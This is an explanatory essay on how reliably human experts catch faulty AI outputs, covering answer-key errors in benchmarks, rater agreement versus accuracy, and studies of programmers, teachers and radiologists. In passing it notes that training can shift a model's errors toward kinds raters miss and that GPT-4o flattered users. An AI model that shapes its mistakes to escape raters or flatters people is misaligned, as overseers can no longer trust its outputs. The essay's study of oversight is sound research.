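These calculations are right only if the mistakes in the key are unrelated to the mistakes raters make. They are probably related, because an output that fools the person writing the key will probably also fool raters with the same training. If a tenth of the outputs listed as good have a fault that the key's writer missed, a rater who spots all of these faults gets a false-alarm rate of at least 10%, while a worse rater who misses them all can get 0%.

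### Planting faults and waiting for consequences

One way to be sure that an output is bad is to plant an error in it. Anthropic's research vendor did this with its dangerous command, and other researchers have used planted errors to test teachers and programmers. But this doesn't show that the unaltered outputs are good, so somebody still has to check them for faults.

Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. If a researcher changes one number in a good answer, the rest of the answer may contradict it, whereas a model that makes a mistake early on often builds the rest of its answer on it. Training can also shift a model's errors towards the kinds raters miss, as it did in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, and a researcher would have to know which kinds those are to plant similar ones. A high $d'$ on planted errors is therefore good evidence that a rater can catch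 errors of the planted kind, but weaker evidence that they can catch others.

Waiting for consequences avoids this problem, since the faults occur naturally. If an approved program crashes, the reviewer missed something, and in accounting people can see whether a correction survives later checks. But usually only accepted outputs have consequences, because nobody runs a program that the reviewer rejected. If half of all outputs are bad, 31% of the outputs rater A accepts will turn out badly, compared with 14% for rater B. An employer who saw only these figures would think B was the better judge, although both have the same $d'$. To estimate hit and false-alarm rates, the employer would have to let some rejected outputs through, which is acceptable for essays but not for drug doses.

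Outcomes also take time and depend partly on luck. A sound business plan can fail, and the reviewer who approved it may still have been right.

### How good are answer keys written by experts?

Most tests of AI knowledge use an answer key that specialists wrote in advance. Several groups have checked the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, so it shows how far such keys can be trusted. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, built the exam with nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the process.

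A question went to human reviewers only if leading AI models had failed it. The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but the organisers did not expect them to verify each solution in full.

Requiring the models to fail keeps out easy questions, but it also lets in questions whose official answers are wrong, because a model that answers one correctly is marked as failing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. Suppose each attempt was a separate question and only 3% had wrong official answers. If the models failed all of those questions, about 2,100 of the 13,000, or 16%, would have wrong official answers.

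The makers' own audits gave a similar figure. The makers had students from leading American universities fully solve a sample of 200 questions in each of two rounds. Organisers, authors and auditors then discussed the apparent errors until they agreed. After removing or revising questions, the makers estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set.

The estimate depends on what counts as disagreement. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, argued in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. A later review of biology, chemistry and health questions put the disagreement rate at about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. The makers prefer several reviewers because sometimes only one of them knew of the decades-old paper that confirmed an answer. That is a good reason to let reviewers talk to each other,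 but not to count votes, since the one person who knows the relevant paper could just as easily be the dissenter.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. They kept 668 as they were, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked explanation, and "uncertain" could mean that the team lacked the expertise to decide, so these figures don't show that three quarters of the answers were wrong.

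One revised question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what share of the draft would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was less than 100%, because the two passes use slightly different arithmetic on real chips. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, as the theory implies. An engineer might reasonably have given the original answer, so the question itself was arguably flawed.

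Wrong keys had a large effect on scores. On items where the revisers changed the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%, and other models gained 30 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.2's calibration error on these items, which measures the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. Many of the confident answers that had been marked wrong were right. A human rater who knew the subject better than the key's author would also be marked down for correct answers. Some of the gain may come from the method, because the revisers used AI models' answers as one sign that a question was faulty, although human experts made the final decisions.

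Experts don't always agree on what went wrong, either. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics PhD students reviewed 250 questions on which a grader had rejected a model's answer, and decided whether the benchmark, the grader or the model was at fault. Two students reviewed 196 of the questions, and they disagreed on 56, or 29%. In 34 of those cases, one student blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the grader, so they agreed that the model wasn't at fault. Only on the other 22, or 11% of the 196, did they disagree about whether the model was at fault.

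Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes HLE-Diamond, the successor to Humanity's Last Exam, as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions. The smaller set can be the better test because adding questions doesn't correct errors in the answer key.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

When there is no answer key, researchers often use the majority view of a panel of experts. This is circular if the experts are also the people being tested. If three raters decide by tossing coins, then for any one rater, the other two disagree half the time, and that rater's vote decides the majority. When the other two agree, the rater matches them half the time by luck. Each rater therefore agrees with the majority 75% of the time, which would give a $d'$ of 1.35, not far below rater A's.

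Leaving each person's own vote out of the answer key brings the coin-tossers' score back to 50%, but it does not help if the experts share a misconception, because they will confirm one another's mistake. Comparing experts with non-experts is then also unfair, since a layperson who is right where the panel is wrong loses marks.

Many projects nonetheless select raters by how much they agree. *Needle in a Haystack* (2022) analyses high-agreement workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who evaluated text summaries. Agreement helps detect careless raters when good and bad outputs are about equally common, because people who click at random then seldom match each other. When most outputs are good, careless raters can match easily. Two raters who each accept a random 95% of outputs, without reading any, will agree about 90% of the time.

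What agreement can tell us about accuracy is easy to work out. When two raters give different verdicts on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If they agree on a share $A$ of the questions, their average accuracy must therefore satisfy

$$\frac{1-A}{2} \;\le\; \text{average accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+A}{2}.$$

When raters often disagree, someone must often be wrong. High agreement makes higher accuracy possible, but it also makes lower accuracy possible, because the raters may all be making the same mistakes.

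*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Nobody knows which proposals would have led to the best research, so the test uses the preferences of experienced researchers as the standard. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years in the field, scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four of them scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

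At first the researchers agreed on 53% of pairs of proposals, when guessing would give 50%. Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only preferences that a researcher held with "strong" confidence after discussion. The final test has 92 pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Researchers from the other discussion pair agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

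The paper calls this 77% figure the researchers' accuracy, but it measures how often they agreed on pairs chosen for being clear-cut. If two researchers were equally good and made unrelated mistakes, 77% agreement would mean each was right about 87% of the time. Without those assumptions, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 11.5% to 88.5%. The best AI model matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of pairs. That is a fair measure of how well it predicts their taste, but a model with better judgement than the researchers would also lose marks for disagreeing with them.

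Recordings of the discussions suggest that some of the researchers' disagreements came from ordinary mistakes. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. One of the researchers is right in these cases, but nobody knows which one yet. In 21% the researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and feasibility, and there may be no fact that could settle those disagreements.

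### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) argue that much disagreement among mental-health experts is of this last kind. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and addiction, and collected a reply to each from four AI models. Three certified psychiatrists, who did not know which model had written each reply, scored all 360 from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm. Before scoring, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going over the scales and practising.

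The main measure of reliability was the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{replies}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{replies}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}.$$

By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor, and the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The lowest was for "boundaries", or whether the AI makes its limitations clear. Disagreement was greatest on replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least on those about ADHD, though the gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was only about a seventh of a point.

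In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different clinical philosophies. Expert A, who gave the highest scores, first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. Expert C, the strictest, stressed that a reply suited to one culture could be wrong for another. C gave a high score for boundaries only if the AI explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

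The psychiatrists' boundaries scores seem to reflect different thresholds more than different perceptions of the replies. C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, while A gave nothing below 3. Jafari and colleagues point out that C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A scored 4, but this is hardly more than C's overall rate. Such differences in strictness lower the ICC through the $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ term. The ICC also falls if the replies are all of similar quality, which is plausible for four capable models. A low ICC therefore doesn't prove that the psychiatrists couldn't tell better replies from worse ones.

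B and C also differed in more than strictness. B's scores for empathy and boundaries were strongly correlated (0.90), while C's were almost unrelated (0.05), so the two raters seem to have meant different things by at least one of those words.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three psychiatrists disagree on principle, and that averaging their scores produces a standard none of them holds. They also doubt that more raters would help. More raters would make the average more repeatable. By the usual formula, the average of 32 psychiatrists like these would have a reliability of 0.75 even on boundaries, so another 32 would produce nearly the same compromise. But that compromise could still be the wrong way to treat a suicidal person.

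### When is there no right answer?

There is a strong case that the disagreement over boundaries is not error, because A and C could state their rules and had applied them consistently. The case is weaker elsewhere. The interviews came after the scoring, so the psychiatrists may have formed some of their philosophy afterwards to explain their scores. With only three people, nobody can separate a school of thought from an individual's habits. Each psychiatrist also scored each reply only once, so we don't know how often they would have scored the same reply differently a week later.

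A coherent philosophy can also be mistaken. A trial could in principle test whether the reminder "I am an AI" makes people in crisis more likely to seek help. Expert A similarly said that telling someone they are doing fine may feel supportive but delay treatment for years. Expert B commented that there is "no blood test for a good response", which makes the truth hard to find but doesn't mean there is none.

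Some questions left out too much to have a definite answer. The probability that a reply will do harm depends on who reads it, and B observed that two raters may imagine different patients. They can then give different probabilities and both be right. Describing the patient in more detail would remove some of this disagreement without anyone changing their philosophy.

If each output really is good or bad but nobody knows which, a rater has a real $d'$ that we can't yet measure. If the experts disagree about what "bad" means, $d'$ is undefined, as with fairness, until someone chooses a definition. In the boundaries scores, for example, suppose a score below 3 means a reply is bad. By A's scores there are no bad replies, so the hit rate is zero divided by zero. By C's scores at least 332 of the 360 replies are bad, and A missed all of them.

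A company can still choose a standard, such as C's rule about reminders, and measure how well raters apply it. The resulting $d'$ would measure skill at applying C's rule, and a rater who thought the rule harmful could still score well. The company can also check whether a conclusion depends on the answer key. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, treats experts' labels as an alternative view instead of the truth. It recalculated its rankings with those labels in place of the original ones, and its main conclusions held. The company could similarly score raters by A's standard and then by C's. Anyone who did well on both would be a safe choice, but if the order reversed, the company would have to decide which psychiatrist was right before deciding whom to hire.

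## Does domain expertise help people catch bad AI outputs?

Programming is a better field than psychiatry for testing whether experts catch more faults, because a program either meets its specification or doesn't. The ideal experiment would give the same mixture of good and bad AI outputs to people with different levels of expertise and compare their $d'$. Few researchers have done quite this. Some count only the faults people catch, and others test experts without a comparison group.

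Expertise seems to help people catch some faults, but not enough to be relied on. In experiments on programming, teaching and mammography, the most expert participants caught between 44% and 57% of the faults.

### Programmers and silent defects

The clearest sign of a benefit comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 36 people produced six small Python functions with an AI agent's help. The functions were ones a gym might need, such as adding up a member's charges. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. On the other two, it contained a "silent" defect that the checks did not detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before handing it over.

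Self-rated beginners repaired 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, with two silent defects each, so the beginners made about two repairs in twelve attempts and the advanced programmers about eight in fourteen. The rank correlation between skill and success was 0.34 (p = 0.041). With 36 people, the 95% interval runs from just above zero to about 0.6, so the true correlation could be strong or close to zero.

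People who often delegated long tasks to an AI agent were no better at catching its mistakes than people who rarely did.

A rater has to accept good outputs as well as catch bad ones, and these results cover only the catching. Dissanayake and colleagues counted repairs to faulty code but did not report how often each group objected to correct code, so nobody can calculate $d'$. Advanced programmers may have been better at telling good code from bad, or they may have been more suspicious of all code.

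The choice of defect mattered even more than skill did:

| Task | Silent defect | Example that reveals it | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merges back-to-back classes | One class starts exactly as another ends | 8% |
| List who attended each class | Drops a member's second class | A member attends two classes | 25% |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading listed | Readings arrive out of time order | 33% |
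| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first request listed | An earlier request appears further down | 45% |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats capitals as different letters | "HIIT" and "hiit" both appear | 50% |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 75% |

Nobody needs special knowledge of gyms to see that these results are wrong. A class that ends at ten doesn't overlap with one that starts at ten. Experienced programmers presumably know better where code like this tends to break, such as at exact boundaries or when the input is out of order.

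### Where knowledge enters the check

Dissanayake and colleagues traced all 71 usable attempts at silent defects step by step.

| Step | Attempts that completed it | Share of attempts at the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required check | 65 | 92% |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | 62% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
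| Repaired it | 26 | 87% |

Participants repaired two further defects without a targeted test, which brings the total to 28.

Most of the 43 unsuccessful attempts failed early. In six, participants did nothing beyond the required check, and in 23 they did only generic checking, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In another five, they examined a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In five more, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not see what it meant. In the last four, they recognised the problem but failed to fix it.

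Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the mistake in the function that ignored refunds, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A participant had to test an approved charge with an equal refund, notice that the balance was not zero, and correct the code. The refund rule was in the brief. Programming knowledge could help someone choose the test and understand the code, but it was most clearly necessary for correcting the code.

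Raters often need only to reject an output, which is easier than repairing it. Participants recognised at least 32 of 71 defects (45%) and repaired 39%, so some of the advanced group's lead may reflect skill at fixing code. Dissanayake and colleagues did not break the steps down by skill, so we can't say at which step beginners fell behind. One participant said in an interview that they understood the expected output but not all of the code, and accepted the code after the tests passed.

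### Programmers whose experience did not help

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found no such advantage for experts. Each assertion was a line of code stating what result a function should return. 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, each judged ten assertions written by older OpenAI models. The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and caught 49.0% of the incorrect ones.

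Those rates give a pooled $d'$ of about 0.62 and a $c$ of about +0.33. As a group, the programmers could tell correct assertions from incorrect ones, but not well, and they leaned towards accepting. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, Python expertise, practice with assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy.

People's accuracy in judging correct and incorrect assertions differed most for a function that returns the items two lists have in common, each listed once. The incorrect assertion looked right, but it rejected some correct results when the first list contained an item more than once. Only 10% of the people who saw it caught the mistake, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. A simple example with the number 1 repeated in the first list exposes the fault, and any Python programmer could follow it, but few people seem to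 have tried it.

The two studies may disagree because they scored people differently. Kaufman and Murali counted mistakes on correct assertions as well as incorrect ones, so participants gained nothing by being suspicious of everything, whereas Dissanayake and colleagues used scoring that rewarded suspicion. If advanced programmers are quicker to suspect an error but no better at telling correct output from incorrect, that would explain both results.

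Chance could also explain the difference. Each person made ten judgements, so luck moves their accuracy by about 15 percentage points in either direction, which could hide a modest benefit of experience. Kaufman and Murali designed their experiment to test whether comments help, and this comparison was exploratory. Dissanayake and colleagues' positive result rests on far fewer people at the two ends of the skill range, so neither study settles whether expertise helps.

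Code written by people poses the same problem. In an earlier experiment, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known security vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also reported more false ones, as one would expect if the developers differed mainly in how much evidence they needed before reporting a vulnerability.

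*Less is More* (Braz and Aeberhard, 2022) shows that people can have relevant knowledge without using it. The online experiment had 150 participants, 71% of whom reported at least three years of professional programming. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Also giving them a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the checklist was tailored to the code.

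Asking reviewers to think about security can't teach them what a vulnerability looks like, so many of them must already have known enough to find one. We would need to know how often they raised false alarms to tell how much of the improvement came from getting better at telling vulnerabilities from harmless code. Still, whether the instructions mention the fault could change the result of a comparison between experts and non-experts.

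### Teachers checking an AI judge

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured false alarms as well as hits in a study of *EduPanel*, an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, use of examples and pacing. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience first scored twelve videos themselves. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, and rated how much they agreed with each one.

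Dong and colleagues planted errors by changing some of the system's scores by at least two points. The raters knew the system could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. The analysis covered 26 planted errors and 80 scores within a point of the reference. An agreement rating of 1 or 2 counted as catching an error.

The raters caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the acceptable scores. This gives

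$$d' = z(0.44) - z(0.10) \approx -0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13,$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.15 - 1.28) \approx +0.72.$$

The positive $c$ means the raters leaned towards accepting the system's scores. With about three quarters of the scores good, that threshold is best if a miss is about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. If misses are much worse than that, the raters accepted scores too readily.

The raters' graded answers had an AUC of 0.77, close to the 0.79 that the two-curve model predicts from a $d'$ of 1.13. The raters therefore had some ability to tell good scores from bad, whatever cut-off defines a catch.

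Larger errors were easier to spot. Raters caught 29% of scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. With the same false-alarm rate, $d'$ is about 0.7, 1.1 and 1.4, respectively. How good these raters appear therefore depends on the size of the errors chosen for the test.

Raters seldom changed their own scores, even when they disagreed with the system. They revised 21% of their scores when the system's score was a planted error and 17% when it was acceptable. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without acting on it. But the raters had already scored the videos, and someone who spots a bad suggestion can reasonably leave their own score alone. It is more worrying when raters move towards the bad suggestion and away from the reference, as they did in 17% of the revisions prompted by planted errors. A company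 would get a better warning from raters' recorded disagreement than from changes in their final scores.

The answer key was also imperfect. One researcher set its scores after reading both the system's comments and the experts' views. The AUC hardly changed when Dong and colleagues instead used keys based on the experts' original scores, but the experts were then being judged partly against their own scores. Before seeing the system's scores, the experts agreed with one another only moderately.

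These results can't show whether expertise helped, because the study had no non-expert group. Dong and colleagues also left out planted errors that raters could recognise only with knowledge from outside the video. This was a reasonable way to keep the test fair, but it removed the errors where a biologist would be most likely to do better than a general teacher.

A video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, contained a mistake that nobody had planted. It placed the copying of DNA in a stage called prophase I, but cells copy their DNA earlier, during interphase. All twelve raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. EduPanel flagged the mistake. The raters were experts in teaching, but the test did not match them to subjects. Each had to judge videos about physics, biology, mathematics and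 computer science, and their teaching experience did not give them the biology they needed to catch this mistake.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

A mammography study more directly compares people with different amounts of experience. Radiologists use standard categories, called BI-RADS, to describe what they see on a mammogram and help decide what to do next. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign these categories to 50 mammograms. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

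| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Pooled $d'$, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

The last column treats the suggestions as outputs to accept or reject. If a suggestion was right, giving any other category counts as a false alarm. If it was wrong, giving the right category counts as a hit, because the radiologist must have rejected the suggestion. Some radiologists may have rejected a wrong suggestion but chosen another wrong category. Those rejections would not count as hits, so the true hit rates and values of $d'$ could be higher.

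Inexperienced radiologists corrected about 20% of the AI's wrong suggestions and departed from about 20% of its right ones. Very experienced radiologists departed from right suggestions at a similar rate but corrected wrong ones much more often. This is stronger evidence that expertise helps than a higher correction rate alone would be, because it shows that the experienced group wasn't just rejecting more suggestions, right and wrong alike.

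When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only with correct suggestions would have seen little benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, even the very experienced group gave the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms. This group had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher.

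The very experienced group had only five radiologists. The experiment compared readings made with right and wrong suggestions, but didn't compare these with unaided readings, so the group may have been better at resisting bad suggestions or better at reading mammograms in general. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so a real one may affect radiologists differently in a clinic.

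*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on 20 brain scans with and without an AI system, so it also measures their unaided skill. The AI marked possible aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, and some of its marks were false. The figures below show how often readers gave the falsely marked scans the lowest suspicion rating. Each group did 30 readings with the AI and 30 without it.

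| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 63% | 63% |

All three groups did about equally well on these scans without AI. Experience made a visible difference only when the AI flagged something that wasn't there. False findings alone can't distinguish a reader who judges the AI's output well from one who ignores it, since neither would be misled. With so few readers, one unusual person could account for much of a group's result.

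*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to contradict these findings. In the study, 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 conditions on chest X-rays, with and without an AI system's estimates. Error was the distance between a radiologist's estimate and the reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the effect of AI was the reduction in that error.

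Yu and colleagues found that the effect of AI assistance varied widely between radiologists, from a worsening of 1.3 points to an improvement of 1.4. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and experience with AI tools all failed to predict how much a radiologist benefited. When they combined the three into one model and split the radiologists by predicted benefit, the group predicted to gain less reduced its error by 0.09 points, and the group predicted to gain more reduced it by 0.07.

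An average over all cases is very weak evidence about who resists the rare, badly wrong estimate, because most of the AI system's estimates were good. In the 176,130 observations where the AI's error was below 20 points, radiologists improved by 0.68 points on average. In the only 371 observations where its error was above 80, they got worse by an average of 16.8 points.

The mammography figures show how an advantage can disappear in this way. Very experienced radiologists were about 26 percentage points more accurate than inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. If only 5% of suggestions had been wrong, that advantage would have added 1.3 points to their overall accuracy. Yu and colleagues also split their radiologists at six years of experience, which puts people with seven years in the same group as people with thirty.

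Measured skill was more informative than experience. Radiologists who made smaller errors alone generally also made smaller errors with AI help. When Yu and colleagues sorted the observations into five groups by unaided error, the average error with AI was 8.0 points in the best group and 14.9 in the worst. However, unaided skill did not reliably predict how much AI changed a radiologist's performance.

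Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' unaided skill on one set of X-rays and the effect of AI on another. This matters because a radiologist who scores badly by chance without AI will probably score better with it, even if the AI did nothing. When they used the same X-rays for both, weaker radiologists falsely appeared to benefit more. Anyone who picks out raters with bad scores, gives them help and then tests them again risks the same error.

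Evidence on fractures weakly suggests that senior doctors have an advantage. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026) pools earlier studies and compares their diagnostic odds ratios. This ratio is the odds that a reader reports a fracture when there is one, divided by the odds that they report one when there isn't. Seniority alone did not significantly predict the ratio. After adjusting for the type of scan, the ratio for junior doctors working with AI was about one eleventh of that for senior ones (95% interval about one sixtieth to one half). However, this comparison is between studies that also differ in other ways, and the ratio measures how well doctors find fractures with an AI system's help, not how well they catch the system's mistakes.

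The evidence about advice from language models is thinner. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes an experiment that gave radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) wrong risk estimates and interpretations of breast images. A response counted as biased if it matched the wrong suggestion. Some residents would make the same mistake unaided, so a match alone doesn't prove that the advice caused the error. The experiment also can't show whether fully trained specialists would do better. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study only had to question a category, whereas a doctor checking a drafted report has to find the faulty sentence first.

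### Researchers judging ideas before anyone tries them

Research is harder to judge, because even an expert often can't tell whether an idea will work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested experts' scores for research ideas by having the ideas carried out. The ideas were about prompting language models, and some were written by researchers and others by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out one idea each and wrote short papers on the results. Another 58 experts then reviewed the work without knowing whether a person or an AI had thought of each idea.

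| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the work began, the experts expected the AI ideas to score 1.2 points higher than the human ones on effectiveness. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 0.7 points lower, although that difference could be due to chance. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly further than scores for the human ideas on every measure that both groups of reviewers used. The second group may have been stricter, but that alone would have lowered both sets of scores equally.

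Experts also struggled to pick out the best ideas within each group. For effectiveness, the correlation between initial and final scores was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas, where a perfect forecast would give 1. For excitement, it was −0.32 for AI ideas and 0.21 for human ideas. These results show little sign of useful foresight, but they are very uncertain because there were only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, so the experts may still have had some.

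The final scores were also opinions, so they are an imperfect standard. But the reviewers who gave them could see what happened when someone tried the idea, whereas the first reviewers often scored ideas on the assumption that the experiments would succeed. Reviewers of the finished papers noticed weak results, as well as missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that the earlier reviews had almost entirely overlooked.

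Changes that researchers made while carrying out the ideas explain only a little of the drop. Six AI ideas called for human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with automatic evaluation, but removing these six ideas did not change the conclusions. For the other ideas, too, the researchers changed only details of the experiments and kept the proposed methods.

Only experts reviewed the ideas, so the study can't show that laypeople would have done as well. It does show that experts can favour AI outputs that turn out to have no advantage. A company that trained a model on the first set of scores would have rewarded it for ideas that sounded better than they were.

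### Which faults need subject knowledge?

It is useful to distinguish faults that raters already have everything they need to recognise from faults that require more knowledge. In the gym tasks, the brief explained how the functions should behave, so anyone who read it carefully and tried the right example could see that the refund was missing. Programming skill helps raters find that example, but they need no further facts about refunds. The flattery in GPT-4o's replies was also in the text for anyone to read.

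The meiosis mistake was different because rewatching the video would not have helped the twelve teachers learn when a cell copies its DNA. A biologist would have had a much better chance of catching it, and so would someone suspicious enough to look it up. Similarly, one of the AI research ideas relied on a dataset that did not exist. The researcher who tried to carry out the idea discovered this, but a search could have revealed it earlier. For faults like these, raters who think to check a reference can partly make up for a lack of expertise.

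Looking things up helps much less with reading a mammogram, because much of the skill is visual. A radiologist can read the definition of every BI-RADS category and still not recognise what is in the image. Years of practice may therefore be more valuable here than in the gym tasks.

Some security faults take more expertise to find than others. In contests where teams built programs and then attacked one another's, people often found simple programming mistakes by accident while testing for something else. Finding mistakes that came from misunderstanding a security property took deeper knowledge and more focused tests, and the teams that had made them rarely found them before an opponent did.

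Some faults are beyond any rater's current knowledge. Specialists can recognise that a research idea repeats earlier work or needs too much computing, but even a senior reviewer may not be able to tell whether the method works if nobody has run the necessary experiment.

This account fits the studies, but it remains a hypothesis because the studies differ in so many other ways. An experiment could test it directly by having biologists and experienced teachers of other subjects check the same AI-written biology lessons. Some lessons would contain contradictions visible on the page, others biology errors, and the rest would be sound. If the account is right, the biologists should have a clearly higher $d'$ for the biology errors but little or no advantage on the contradictions.

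## Why might expertise fail to predict who catches them?

Advanced programmers, experienced teachers and veteran radiologists all missed roughly half of the faults, and in several studies years of experience made no visible difference. Expertise may be of little use for this job, it may help but be hard to detect in small studies, or researchers may have measured something else and called it expertise. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they call for different responses, such as a longer test or a different kind of rater.

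### How a real effect can disappear from the data

Suppose that, among everyone who applies for a rating job, knowledge of the subject has a correlation of 0.5 with true ability to tell good outputs from bad. (A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means that either predicts the other exactly.) The employer never sees true ability, only a test score that is partly luck. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Luck widens the spread of scores without adding to their connection with knowledge, so it weakens the correlation:

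$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of the knowledge measure} \times \text{reliability of the detection test}}$$

An unreliable detection test weakens the observed correlation between knowledge and detection, an effect statisticians call attenuation. If knowledge is measured perfectly and the detection test has a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 shows up as $0.5 \times \sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.35.

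A reliability of 0.5 is realistic. On a test with 20 bad and 20 good outputs, rater A's $d'$ had a standard error of 0.48. If raters' true $d'$ has a standard deviation of 0.5, the test's reliability is $0.5^2/(0.5^2+0.48^2)$, or 0.52.

Hiring shrinks the correlation again. A study of working radiologists leaves out everyone who never qualified, so the people in it differ less in knowledge than the public does, and knowledge has less chance to make a difference. This is range restriction. If $u$ is the standard deviation of knowledge among the people hired, divided by its value among all applicants, then

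$$r_{\text{restricted}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}.$$

If knowledge follows a bell curve and the employer hires only the top half, $u$ is 0.60. The last column below shows how many people a study would need for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

| What the study compares with knowledge | Correlation | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| True ability, all applicants | 0.50 | 29 |
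| Score on a test with reliability 0.5, all applicants | 0.35 | 61 |
| The same score, top half of applicants | 0.22 | about 160 |
| The same score, top fifth of applicants | 0.17 | about 260 |

Even if knowledge mattered a lot, a study of 30 people from the top half would find a significant correlation only about one time in five. A null result from 30 qualified people is therefore weak evidence that knowledge doesn't matter.

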